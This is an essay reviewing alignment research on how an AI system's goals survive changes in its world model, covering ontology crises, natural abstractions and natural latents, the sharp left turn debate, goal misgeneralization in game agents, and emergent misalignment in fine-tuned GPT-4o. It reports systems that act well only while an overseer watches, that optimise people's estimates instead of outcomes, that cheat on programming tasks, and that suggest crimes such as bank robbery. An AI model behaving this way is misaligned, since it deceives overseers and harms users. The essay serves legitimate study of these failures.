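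De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The best map it found matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square corresponded to the old second or the old third, with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal assigns a value of 1 to the right-hand square and 0 to the others, which is what most people would expect.

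Other goals would give less obvious answers. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. The 0.5 comes from a criterion that concerns only prediction, not from anyone's judgment that the middle square is half as good.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and that two models of one reality will be nearly equivalent. A corridor of five squares is nearly equivalent to a corridor of four, but it is much less clear that a future system's world model would be nearly equivalent to the one people use to think about fairness.

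Colthurst (2013) objected that the agent usually wouldn't have to construct the map φ, because evidence strong enough to change its ontology would tend to suggest the map as well. For example, special relativity limited relative speeds, which had been unlimited before, but it also came with a rule for combining speeds under that limit. This is a good reason to expect that a system could keep track of what its old concepts referred to. Colthurst's larger complaint was that the translated utility function may not be what the agent wants, even if it "type-checks", meaning that it accepts states of the new model and returns a number.

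### Ghosts and mass graves

De Blanc's agent has access to both of its models, but a system that works for a person has to translate from that person's world model, which the system can't inspect and the person can't fully describe.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) represents a person as an agent who has a causal model of the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. The utility depends on variables in the model, most of which are latent. Nobody directly observes another person's happiness, for instance, or the position of every atom in a tree. But people care about the actual values of these variables, not only their own estimates. For example, someone can hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out.

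Now suppose a system shows this person pictures from various possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention, and none of the pictures shows it. The person ranks this world about as high as a similar one without a genocide. In a few other worlds the pictures include news reports about mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. These rankings fit the goal of keeping genocide out of the news better than the goal of preventing it. *The pointers problem distilled*, a later summary, concludes that such rankings aren't enough on their own, because the system would end up optimising people's estimates of how well the world satisfies their values.

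If the system instead described its possible actions and asked people to rank them, people would have to foresee the consequences themselves, and some actions might not fit into their world model at all. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern person judging a plan that involves genetic engineering.

So far the difficulty resembles that of the human simulator. Wentworth adds that in some cases there may be no right answer for the system to learn. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate world model corresponds to them. A system that adopts the person's model will predict badly, but the person's values may be undefined in a better model.

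This argument does not involve the size of the system's world model. The problem would get worse as the world model grew if each gain in predictive accuracy took the system further from the human model. But a system that models the world better also models people better, including their belief in ghosts, and this could help it work out what they would want if they learned the truth.

Wentworth partly answers this argument himself. A tree is also a latent variable, but the concept refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about the others. Even a system with a radically different world model could notice this pattern, because noticing it improves predictions. Much of what people care about may also be patterns of this kind. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* makes a related point about heat. Physics contains no basic substance called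 heat, but it would be silly to stop valuing warmth for that reason, or to demand that the lowest level of reality match people's built-in ideas.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post questions whether people's values belong to one fixed world model. The reviewer argues that because people learn, their initial picture is better described as a loose framework that many detailed theories could fill in. In the reviewer's formal version, every theory comes with a map from its states back to the framework, and the utility of a state is the utility of whatever it maps to. This resembles de Blanc's method, except that each theory already includes the map, so nobody has to find one after a crisis. A person can then care about latent variables without knowing which theory is true. However, the framework itself never changes, so it has to be loose enough for every theory that might turn out to be right,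 and a framework that treats ghosts as basic would still cause problems.

### A model made of quantum fields

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, tried to find the one belief that accounts for most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis were false, Wentworth would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable. A faithful translation of a human concept into the system's internal terms would then be very long, so developers would need very high precision to instil it. He adds that systems' ontologies would, if anything, become more alien as they became more powerful, though he doesn't argue for this at length. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right to reject the hypothesis at perhaps 10–20%.

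In the comments, someone asked what the difficulty was, arguing that a system that talks with people must be able to reason about human concepts, and that a physicist can still solve a mechanics problem without using relativity. Wentworth answered with an extreme case, a system that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model includes people, because it includes the fields that make them up. But the system could win someone's approval without having a concept of approval. It could simulate the consequences of each sound its loudspeaker could make, then choose the sound that leads to the outcome it is aiming for. It could pass an exam in the same way, by predicting the grader's physical behaviour instead of thinking about the questions.

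The questioner then asked why it would matter whether such a system used human concepts if it could act just as well without them. Wentworth replied that it would act well by the standard of its own goal, which would also be expressed in quantum fields. Another commenter added that predicting approval works only while there is somebody whose approval can be predicted. Suppose that training rewards the system for plans that an overseer accepts. While the overseer is in the room, her accepting or rejecting a plan is a physical event that the system can predict with its simulation. Once the system acts where nobody will ever look, it would have to predict what she would have accepted, and no event in the world corresponds to that.

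At that point the system has to rely on whatever it learned that gave the right results in training. It may have learned to predict the sound waves in the region of air where the overseer used to speak. This would have matched her opinions perfectly while she was there. After she leaves, the system can still predict the sound waves in that region, but they are no longer related to her opinions.

Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter, objected that training would give the system practice at the step that is supposed to fail. To predict the next word of a philosophy book, this system would simulate the philosopher and read the next word out of the simulation. It would do the same for a vast number of other authors, so getting from fields to opinions would be one of the things it had practised most. Developers also test a model on documents it didn't see in training. A trick that depended on one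 location would probably fail such a test, and a company would have a financial reason to fix the failure.

The defender of the example answered that somebody still wrote the test documents. In the worrying cases nobody writes anything, so developers have nothing to compare the system's behaviour with.

Developers could narrow this gap by letting the system act first and then picking some of its actions at random for a person to judge. If the system can't predict which actions they will pick, it will lose reward by following a rule that fails whenever nobody looks. But a system that simulates the whole building might be able to predict the choice, and random checks don't help with actions whose effects people can't evaluate. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that simulates the world in this much detail, and nobody expects such a system to exist. Wentworth doesn't think a strong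 AI would simulate the world this way, and said he was playing devil's advocate. A system with limited computing power has to summarise, and some of its summaries may be close to human concepts.

### From electrons to effort

Yudkowsky joined the same discussion, and his view there depended on the kind of concept. He had made no such distinction in the passage that Wentworth quoted from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). That passage describes an AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and says that very likely nothing inside GPT-3 would translate well into comprehensible human thinking.

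In his 2024 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected AI and human concepts to match best when they serve purely to predict the natural world. He expected a worse match for concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them.

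Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". How easy a proof is depends on how much effort a particular reader needs, and an AI may not have anything like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky allowed that "easy to understand" may be general enough for a mapping between the human concept and the AI's to exist. But he considers both human values and corrigibility, which is roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it, to be heavily reflective.

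Martin Randall, another commenter, compared the two statements and called the differences stark, but he wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had changed his mind. Yudkowsky had said he wasn't particularly happy with the 2022 list, and he wrote the later comment in a conversation, one day after Wentworth's post.

If the graded view is right, the mismatch is largest for the concepts that people most want to convey through feedback. Researchers could then infer little about those concepts from success with others. For example, finding a clean representation of electrons in a model would teach them almost nothing about how it represents consent.

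Lucius Bushnaq replied that a system needs reflective human concepts to predict people, even if it has no use for them itself. Knowing the correct answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict the mistakes students will make. Similarly, people often try to explain what they would value if they had thought harder, and don't quite manage it. A system could predict their words and later actions more easily if it had worked out what they were trying to say. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that two people's concepts also differ, and asked how much difference is too much. Without an answer, someone who holds the graded view can expect some trouble but can't tell whether it is serious.

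Bushnaq's reply is about whether the system has the concept, and doesn't show that feedback would select it. Yudkowsky raised this worry separately in the same discussion. He doubted that current training methods could reliably point a system at what its builders intended, even if a fairly short mapping existed, and he guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect such training to work reliably either.

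### What corrects beliefs but not goals

Suppose a delivery robot believes a locked door is open. When it fails to get through, it can correct its belief without help. Suppose it has also learned from customer ratings to leave parcels where they look safe in the confirmation photo, rather than where they are safe. If the company stops collecting complaints, nothing the robot observes will correct this goal. It will see that parcels disappear, and may become very good at predicting which ones, but the losses won't count against its goal, which is only to make parcels look safe in the photo.

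*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews a long debate about this asymmetry. It quotes Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, but not at a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment. His colleague Nate Soares expects a "sharp left turn" at some point, when a system will quickly master fields such as physics and bioengineering and its good behaviour will then turn out to have been shallow.

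The argument applies to systems that keep learning after people have stopped giving feedback. Byrnes divides such learning into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. A system that can do this in every field will come up with options that nobody considered in training, and will then have to apply its goals to them. It can find out whether its inventions work by trying them, but it has no equally direct test of whether they are good.

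Byrnes thought the AI systems available when he wrote could not learn like this to any significant degree. He noted that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture, though he thought this might soon be out of date. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 suggest this has changed. But Lean could check many of those proofs, and as Byrnes points out, moral philosophy has no comparable way to check answers.

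Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with human history. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to leave descendants, but once people could reason well enough to pursue that goal deliberately, they invented condoms instead. Byrnes and Quintin Pope, a critic of the sharp left turn, both consider evolution a poor model for trained systems. Evolution changes genomes over many generations, but people acquire knowledge and skills within a lifetime. Byrnes compares the genome to the code that sets up training, and a person's lifetime learning to the training itself. In this comparison, the closest counterpart to evolution would be a developer's automated search for a handful of good settings.

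He offers a different story instead. A designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to reproduce successfully. She gives them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and other drives, tests them in Africa and goes away. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. In her tests, the drives had led to behaviour that helped people reproduce, even though reproduction was nobody's explicit goal. As people gained more power over their surroundings, the absence of that goal mattered more and more.

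People disagree about whether Ev should be disappointed. In Byrnes's summary, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that people haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes answers that several different intentions could have led Ev to the same design, so we can't tell from the story whether she would be pleased, though she would certainly be surprised.

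Feedback-trained systems differ from Ev's humans in ways that favour the optimists. Ev could specify only crude drives, but a commenter on Byrnes's review points out that language models learn from millions of anecdotes, case law and thousands of philosophy books, which give them a far more detailed account of what people want. Another commenter observes that human drives respond to simple sensory signals such as sweetness, whereas a goal that refers to a concept should generalise further. Such a goal might improve as the world model grows, because a system that wants people to be healthy will understand health better as it learns medicine.

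Pope and Beren Millidge argue that alignment may generalise further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to tell what people want than to work out how to achieve it. Byrnes gives himself as an example, since he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If feedback can convey preferences at all, it can convey preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do, and a system that is unsure can ask.

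Ev was also absent for 100,000 years, whereas developers can keep supervising their systems. Byrnes agrees that continued supervision would change the picture a great deal. But he doubts that people will keep up once systems can develop new ideas on their own, and he asks whether a motive such as obedience would survive repeated changes in a system's ontology. The asymmetry alone doesn't imply that the motive would fail, because a goal that the world never corrects may have been right from the start. But if the goal was slightly wrong, a more capable system will find more situations in which the difference matters.

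One commenter hoped that developers could fix such errors gradually, because each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last. Byrnes replied that he worries about the transition to open-ended learning, whether it is fast or slow, and that nobody can settle what will happen to a system's goals during that transition by observing systems that haven't gone through it.

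## Arguments that human concepts survive in a more capable system

In Yudkowsky's diamond example, the system lost its goal because carbon atoms disappeared from its world model. This would be less of a danger if the concepts people use were also the most useful ones for a much more knowledgeable system, because the system would then keep them, or something close to them, for its own purposes.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

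AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, presents the natural abstraction hypothesis as a claim about both the world and minds. Describing a car wheel atom by atom would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but you can work out how it affects things at a distance from a few numbers describing, for example, its shape and how it turns. According to the hypothesis, most things have a short summary of this kind, and different minds, including aliens and superintelligent machines, will settle on much the same summaries because they are the most efficient ones. Ordinary human concepts would be roughly these summaries.

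If it is true, telling a system what to do should be easier. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Babies must therefore do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Quine's linguist would have the same advantage if he and the speaker both already grouped the world into rabbits rather than rabbit parts.

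Suppose a system has 1,000 candidate meanings for an instruction, and each correction rules out half of those that remain. Ten corrections would leave about one candidate. If it started with a trillion candidates, it would need about forty corrections. So knowing more concepts need not make feedback much less effective, as long as the corrections distinguish between the candidates. They may not distinguish between a direct translator and a human simulator.

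If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, researchers would also have a better chance of understanding a model's internals. They could look there for a concept such as honesty, and perhaps build a goal from what they found. AISafety.info doubts that a complete moral outlook, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is a natural abstraction, but thinks that some parts of human values may be, along with some of the things those values are about. It says nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true. Measurements of existing AI models seem consistent with it, but nobody has data on systems with greater general ability than people.

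### Different senses and different aims

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that minds share concepts mostly because the minds are alike, not because of the structure of the world. If two otherwise identical systems explored the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, the first might develop a concept of blue that the second lacks. Limited brains have a similar effect. A tarantula could not form a concept of Bulgaria, even if it needed one. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds tend to learn the same concepts, could restrict it to minds with similar senses, surroundings, brains and goals, but with enough restrictions the hypothesis would be only that identical minds have identical concepts.

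To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a game played by two systems with the same senses and the same limits. The game has a grid of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white, and a player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One system gets points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other gets points for black pixels in the central 4 × 4 square and white pixels around the edge. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "centre" and "edge".

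One defender replied in the comments that systems don't need similar senses or goals to converge on the same concepts if they are capable enough. People can't see radio waves or ultraviolet light, but they developed concepts of both as they learned more. Less capable systems may pick up different subsets of the natural concepts, depending on their senses and goals, but a system with general abilities would eventually need nearly all of them. It could avoid them by simulating everything in detail, but that would take an enormous amount of computing power or data. The defender also accepted that if such systems had different goals and did not converge, this would count against the hypothesis.

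This argument answers the camera example better than the pixel game. A system with a black-and-white camera could still discover blue light with a prism and a light meter, but on an empty grid "edge" is no more useful than "top half". Another commenter suggested putting both systems on the same board. Their goals conflict on 18 of the 36 pixels, so the first system would have to learn "centre" and "edge" to predict what the second will do.

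The essay considers a similar point about honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find flowers. People can learn what the dances mean, but it took them years of study, and they had to want to know. An AI system that deals with people every day has good reason to study them, so the requirement of wanting to know may be easy to meet. But the first player would then understand "edge" only as something the second player cares about, and would go on filling in the top half.

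### Two conditions for translation

Wentworth and Lorell turn the informal hypothesis into a precise question. Suppose a person and an AI system make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. When can the person be sure that her latent variable is a function of the system's, so that the value of the system's variable is enough to work out the value of hers?

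She can be sure if her variable, Λ, meets two conditions, which together make it a natural latent. The first is mediation. Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

If a die has an unknown bias, for example, early rolls help you predict later ones, but they stop helping once you know the bias.

The second condition is redundancy. You can work out Λ from either part alone, using some functions f₁ and f₂:

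Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of its picture, because any one patch is enough to identify the colour.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one portion by studying those in a distant one. An earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, gives the example of two random sets of 1,000 dogs. You can learn the general properties of dogs from either set, and once you know them, you can learn little more about the dogs in one set by studying those in the other.

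The central theorem is that a latent variable which mediates between two parts determines any latent variable that is redundant across them. To prove the exact case, suppose the system's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, and the person's variable is redundant across them. For any fixed value of the system's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both give the value of the person's variable, so they are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so the person's variable has just one possible value for each value of the system's.

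The system's variable doesn't have to be a natural latent. It only has to account fully for the connection between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell also show that if the person's variable mediates, redundancy is the only way to get the guarantee. The system might use the raw data X₁ as its latent variable, because X₁ trivially mediates. The person's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, of X₂ alone. (Without the requirement that it mediate, a constant that carries no information about the world would also qualify.)

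A system that stored raw data, such as the position and speed of every molecule in one portion of gas, could meet the theorem's conditions, and so could one that modelled the world as quantum fields. Temperature is a function of what such a system stores, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that function can be or provide a way to find it, so it doesn't rule out the ever longer definitions that Christiano and colleagues worry about. However, Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited capacity to pass information around internally will tend to use a natural latent, because it contains the least information that a mediating variable can contain. A natural latent also contains the most information that a redundant variable can contain, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

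Redundancy also excludes some facts that people care about. If a thief leaves a perfect fake, neither of two cameras in the vault will show that the diamond is gone. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* raised this as a remaining difficulty, since ordinary sensors often fall far short of determining the things people care about. Thefts may be so rare that either camera alone is almost always right about whether the diamond is there, but its few errors would be exactly the cases the owner worries about.

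### Two batches of coin flips

The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits of entropy. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who has a coin and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

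The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches because, if Carol knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch would tell her nothing more about the second. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant because she can determine it with certainty from the first batch and can usually guess it from the second. For example, if the second batch has 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too. She is in real doubt only if the second batch has close to 500 heads. Averaged over all possible results, her uncertainty is 0.058 bits.

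We can check this figure roughly. With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The majority is therefore in doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, which happens with probability 0.06. When it does, the uncertainty is about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

In general, the uncertainty that remains about the redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here this gives

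0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

So someone who knows the coin's bias can almost always tell which result was in the majority. The bound falls to 0.058 bits if we count the two batches' redundancy errors separately, because Carol makes no error when she reads the majority directly from the first batch.

Translation works in only one direction here, because the bias almost determines whether a batch is "mostly heads" but can't be worked out from that description alone. If all you knew about the first batch was that it was mostly heads, you would expect around 750 heads in the second. If you knew it had 900 heads, you would expect around 900. A system that uses a finer concept can therefore still express a coarser one, which is encouraging if human concepts are the coarse ones.

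As is typical, the conditions hold only approximately in Carol's example. Suppose one camera always shows correctly whether a lamp is on, and a second camera gets it wrong 1% of the time. No fact about the lamp is certain from each feed alone, so the feeds have no exact natural latent. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) notes that 1% noise is enough to destroy exact natural latents, and *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) adds that most probability distributions don't have one. An approximate one may be good enough. The first camera's picture, for example, mediates exactly, and if the lamp is on half the time, someone who sees only the second feed has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about that picture.

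The situation is less clear for a quantity like the bias, which neither batch of flips determines exactly. A looser version of redundancy requires only that each part contain nearly everything the other could reveal about the variable. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate natural latent of this looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem is still open.

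### When the system predicts better

Carol holds both concepts, but if one person could think only in terms of "mostly heads" and another only in terms of the exact bias, they would make different predictions about the second batch. To derive a guarantee about two agents from the theorem, Wentworth and Lorell have to assume that both assign the same probability to every combination of observations. A far more capable system will not do this in general. However, the assumption applies only to the two parts of the world in question, so a system could know much more than its overseer about proteins and still agree with her about the temperature of the room.

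A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* reasoned that if its theorems needed predictions to agree only approximately, some of a superintelligence's concepts would have to map onto human ones wherever it predicted only slightly better than people do. The authors confirmed the reasoning but said that the theorems do not always hold under approximate agreement.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), from the same line of research, gives a counterexample in which two agents predict the output of a channel that carries a million-bit message. The first agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, but allows a chance of about 1 in 2⁵⁰ that it is random and unrelated to the input. The second is almost certain that the output is random and gives copying the same tiny chance. The first agent's natural latent is the whole message, while the second's is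 empty because it expects the input and output to have nothing in common. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits, although the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Longer messages can make the difference between the latents arbitrarily large relative to the divergence.

Two agents who disagree about whether a channel works don't seem to make nearly the same predictions, as the essay concedes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness here. But a more capable system could well disagree with people in this way. Suppose someone believes that people born under the same star sign share a temperament, and a system knows that they don't. Her concept of this temperament is meant to explain a connection that doesn't exist, so the system may have no corresponding variable, except in its model of what she believes. If instead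 the system finds a connection where people see only coincidence, it gains a concept that they lack, but no human concept is lost.

In one of the essay's several partial remedies, both agents build their latent variables by resampling, which means drawing a new value for each part of the data from its probability distribution given the other parts. In the channel example, the resulting variables still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A later addition to the essay proves a general bound of this kind but calls it mediocre, partly because the permitted error grows with the number of variables.

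*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) proves a related theorem about a weighted average of several models' predictions. If a latent variable is approximately natural for the average, and stays so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural for each model. The models therefore don't have to agree in advance, but someone has to find a variable that meets this condition.

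*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. Under conditions that correspond to mediation and redundancy, a short program can compute one agent's latent variable from the other's. This result bears directly on the worry about long definitions, but it still requires both agents to explain the same data points, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given task.

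So the mathematical results give the most assurance about features that appear in many places at once, in areas where a more capable system's predictions are not very different from people's. They do not yet show that concepts such as fairness or consent are such features. One author wrote in the forum discussion that anyone who tries to apply the results directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused".

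### Concepts learned from human text

Another argument for optimism is that models learn to predict human writing in pretraining, so they have to pick up many human concepts, whether or not alien minds would share them.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) makes a version of this argument about GPT-4, in response to earlier writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre, but doesn't specify that she should arrive unhurt. The essay argues that people value too many things to easily put them all into a wish. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said.

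Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, being able to tell people which outcomes are good, and caring about good outcomes. Understanding alone may not help much, because the system might lie or stay silent. He argues that GPT-4 was well on the way to distinguishing good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an average person, and that writers at the institute had expected this to be hard. Developers could soon ask such a model how good an outcome is and use its answers as a stand-in for human values. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

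People could judge GPT-4's answers for themselves, so its success is mainly evidence about outcomes that people understand. Using its answers as a goal is also riskier than asking it for advice, because a powerful system that searches for whatever the model rates highest will tend to find outcomes that the model rates wrongly. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* calls such outcomes adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a weakness in a model. In one of its scenarios, a system has the goal of making diamonds, and a language model judges whether it has succeeded. The system then makes whichever objects take the least effort to produce and still pass as diamonds.

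The essay uses "mesatranslation" for translation to and from ontologies poorer than the human one, and "metatranslation" for translation between human ontologies and richer ones. Many of the standard stories in which a machine takes a wish too literally are about poorer ontologies. The author expects ordinary progress to solve most of these problems, and Barnett's evidence supports this. The harder case is a system whose goal stays at a human level while the rest of its world model grows far beyond it. The essay suggests training models on the literature of different eras and translating between them. The author thinks this would probably work, but the distance between centuries of human thought is likely much smaller than the distance between people and a superhuman system.

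When the author wrote, all language models seemed to lag behind people's understanding of the world, though one commenter already doubted that this was strictly true. A model that overtakes people in some field won't necessarily lose the concepts it learned from their writing, since it still needs those concepts to deal with people. But they may not be enough to classify new cases it discovers. Suppose it invents a treatment that cures a disease and slightly changes what patients enjoy. Even if the model understands "healthy" exactly as people do, that concept may not determine whether these patients are healthy, just as the old definition of diamond didn't determine whether carbon-14 counted.

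### Knowing a concept and acting on it

The usual reply to arguments like Barnett's is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* quotes a well-known passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI with the goal "make us happy" implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. The AI may know that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it cares about what they meant only as far as this helps it achieve that goal.

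Soares has said that most of the alignment problem seems to him to be pointing a powerful system at anything at all, rather than working out what to point it at. Barnett accepts the distinction but thinks the institute's writers used to expect serious trouble with both. Whoever is right about the history, Soares's reply shows that good answers about values are not enough to establish what guides a system's behaviour, though it doesn't show that feedback will fail.

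If the system has already learned the right concept from human text, feedback should at least have less to teach it. In Pope and Millidge's view, the system could also understand a human preference well before it could do much about it.

However, human writing is also full of people who flatter their employers, tell examiners what they want to hear and behave well when someone is watching. A model trained on it will learn the concept "what the rater would like to hear" about as well as "what is true", which makes both easier for human feedback to select.

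## Training experiments on which concept a signal conveys

When two concepts fit the same feedback, researchers can find out which one a system has learned by training it on cases where the concepts agree and testing it on cases where they don't. Early experiments of this kind used small agents that played video games.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left end of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward in every level. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally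 ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin, but the two goals led to the same behaviour in every training level. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went after it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

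Saying that the agent learned to go right simplifies the result a little. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents got the coin more often than an agent that ignored it would by accident, but the difference may not mean much. In a re-run, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that moved right at random. The trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

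The agent also learned two different wrong goals. One part, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high values to positions by the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. So even in this small system, the same reward taught two different concepts, something like "go right" to the actor and something like "reach the wall" to the critic.

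In another game, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, the agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is hard to call a mistake, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The choice depended on the agents' inductive bias, which the theorem about indifferent training methods leaves open.

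Agents can also learn a wrong goal that fits the reward only loosely. In a third game, agents got points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so looking for them helped the agents score. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests.

### Insecure code

These agents knew nothing before their training, whereas a language model has already learned many concepts from pretraining. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a fairly small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it also began to give toxic and otherwise worrying answers to questions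 unrelated to programming. This effect is now known as emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code when the requests gave an educational reason for wanting it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Inoculation Prompting*, that models from the educational control wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without that reason. Both sets of examples taught the same skill, but only one changed the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the code alone can't explain the difference. What the exchange implies about somebody who would write such code seems to matter.

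Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and also got it by training models on bad advice in areas such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance and asked it for ten quick ways to get money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Some of the training answers were absurdly wrong, such as telling people never to see a doctor, and others were wrong in subtle, technical ways. The subtle ones caused slightly more misalignment.

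The rate of broad misbehaviour depends heavily on the model and the data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner, Soligo and others in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured a misalignment rate of only 4.48% in a 32-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

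Some bad training data doesn't produce the effect, at least on the usual tests. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' main test, although other tests showed that they had become more deceptive. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed answers that people had written, the model became misaligned only to the extent that it also became incoherent.

Harmful content isn't necessary for broad misalignment either. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models also became broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on a matching set of popular tastes didn't have this effect. The unpopular tastes don't seem to demonstrate malice, so the models may have learned something vaguer, such as "answer in ways that a normal assistant wouldn't".

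### Why the broad lesson is the easy one

A developer who wants a model to give bad advice about cars and behave normally otherwise must teach it both to give the bad advice and to limit it to cars. If all the examples are about cars, they don't show the model how to behave on other topics. CoinRun had the same gap, since no training level showed the agent what to do about a coin in the middle of the level.

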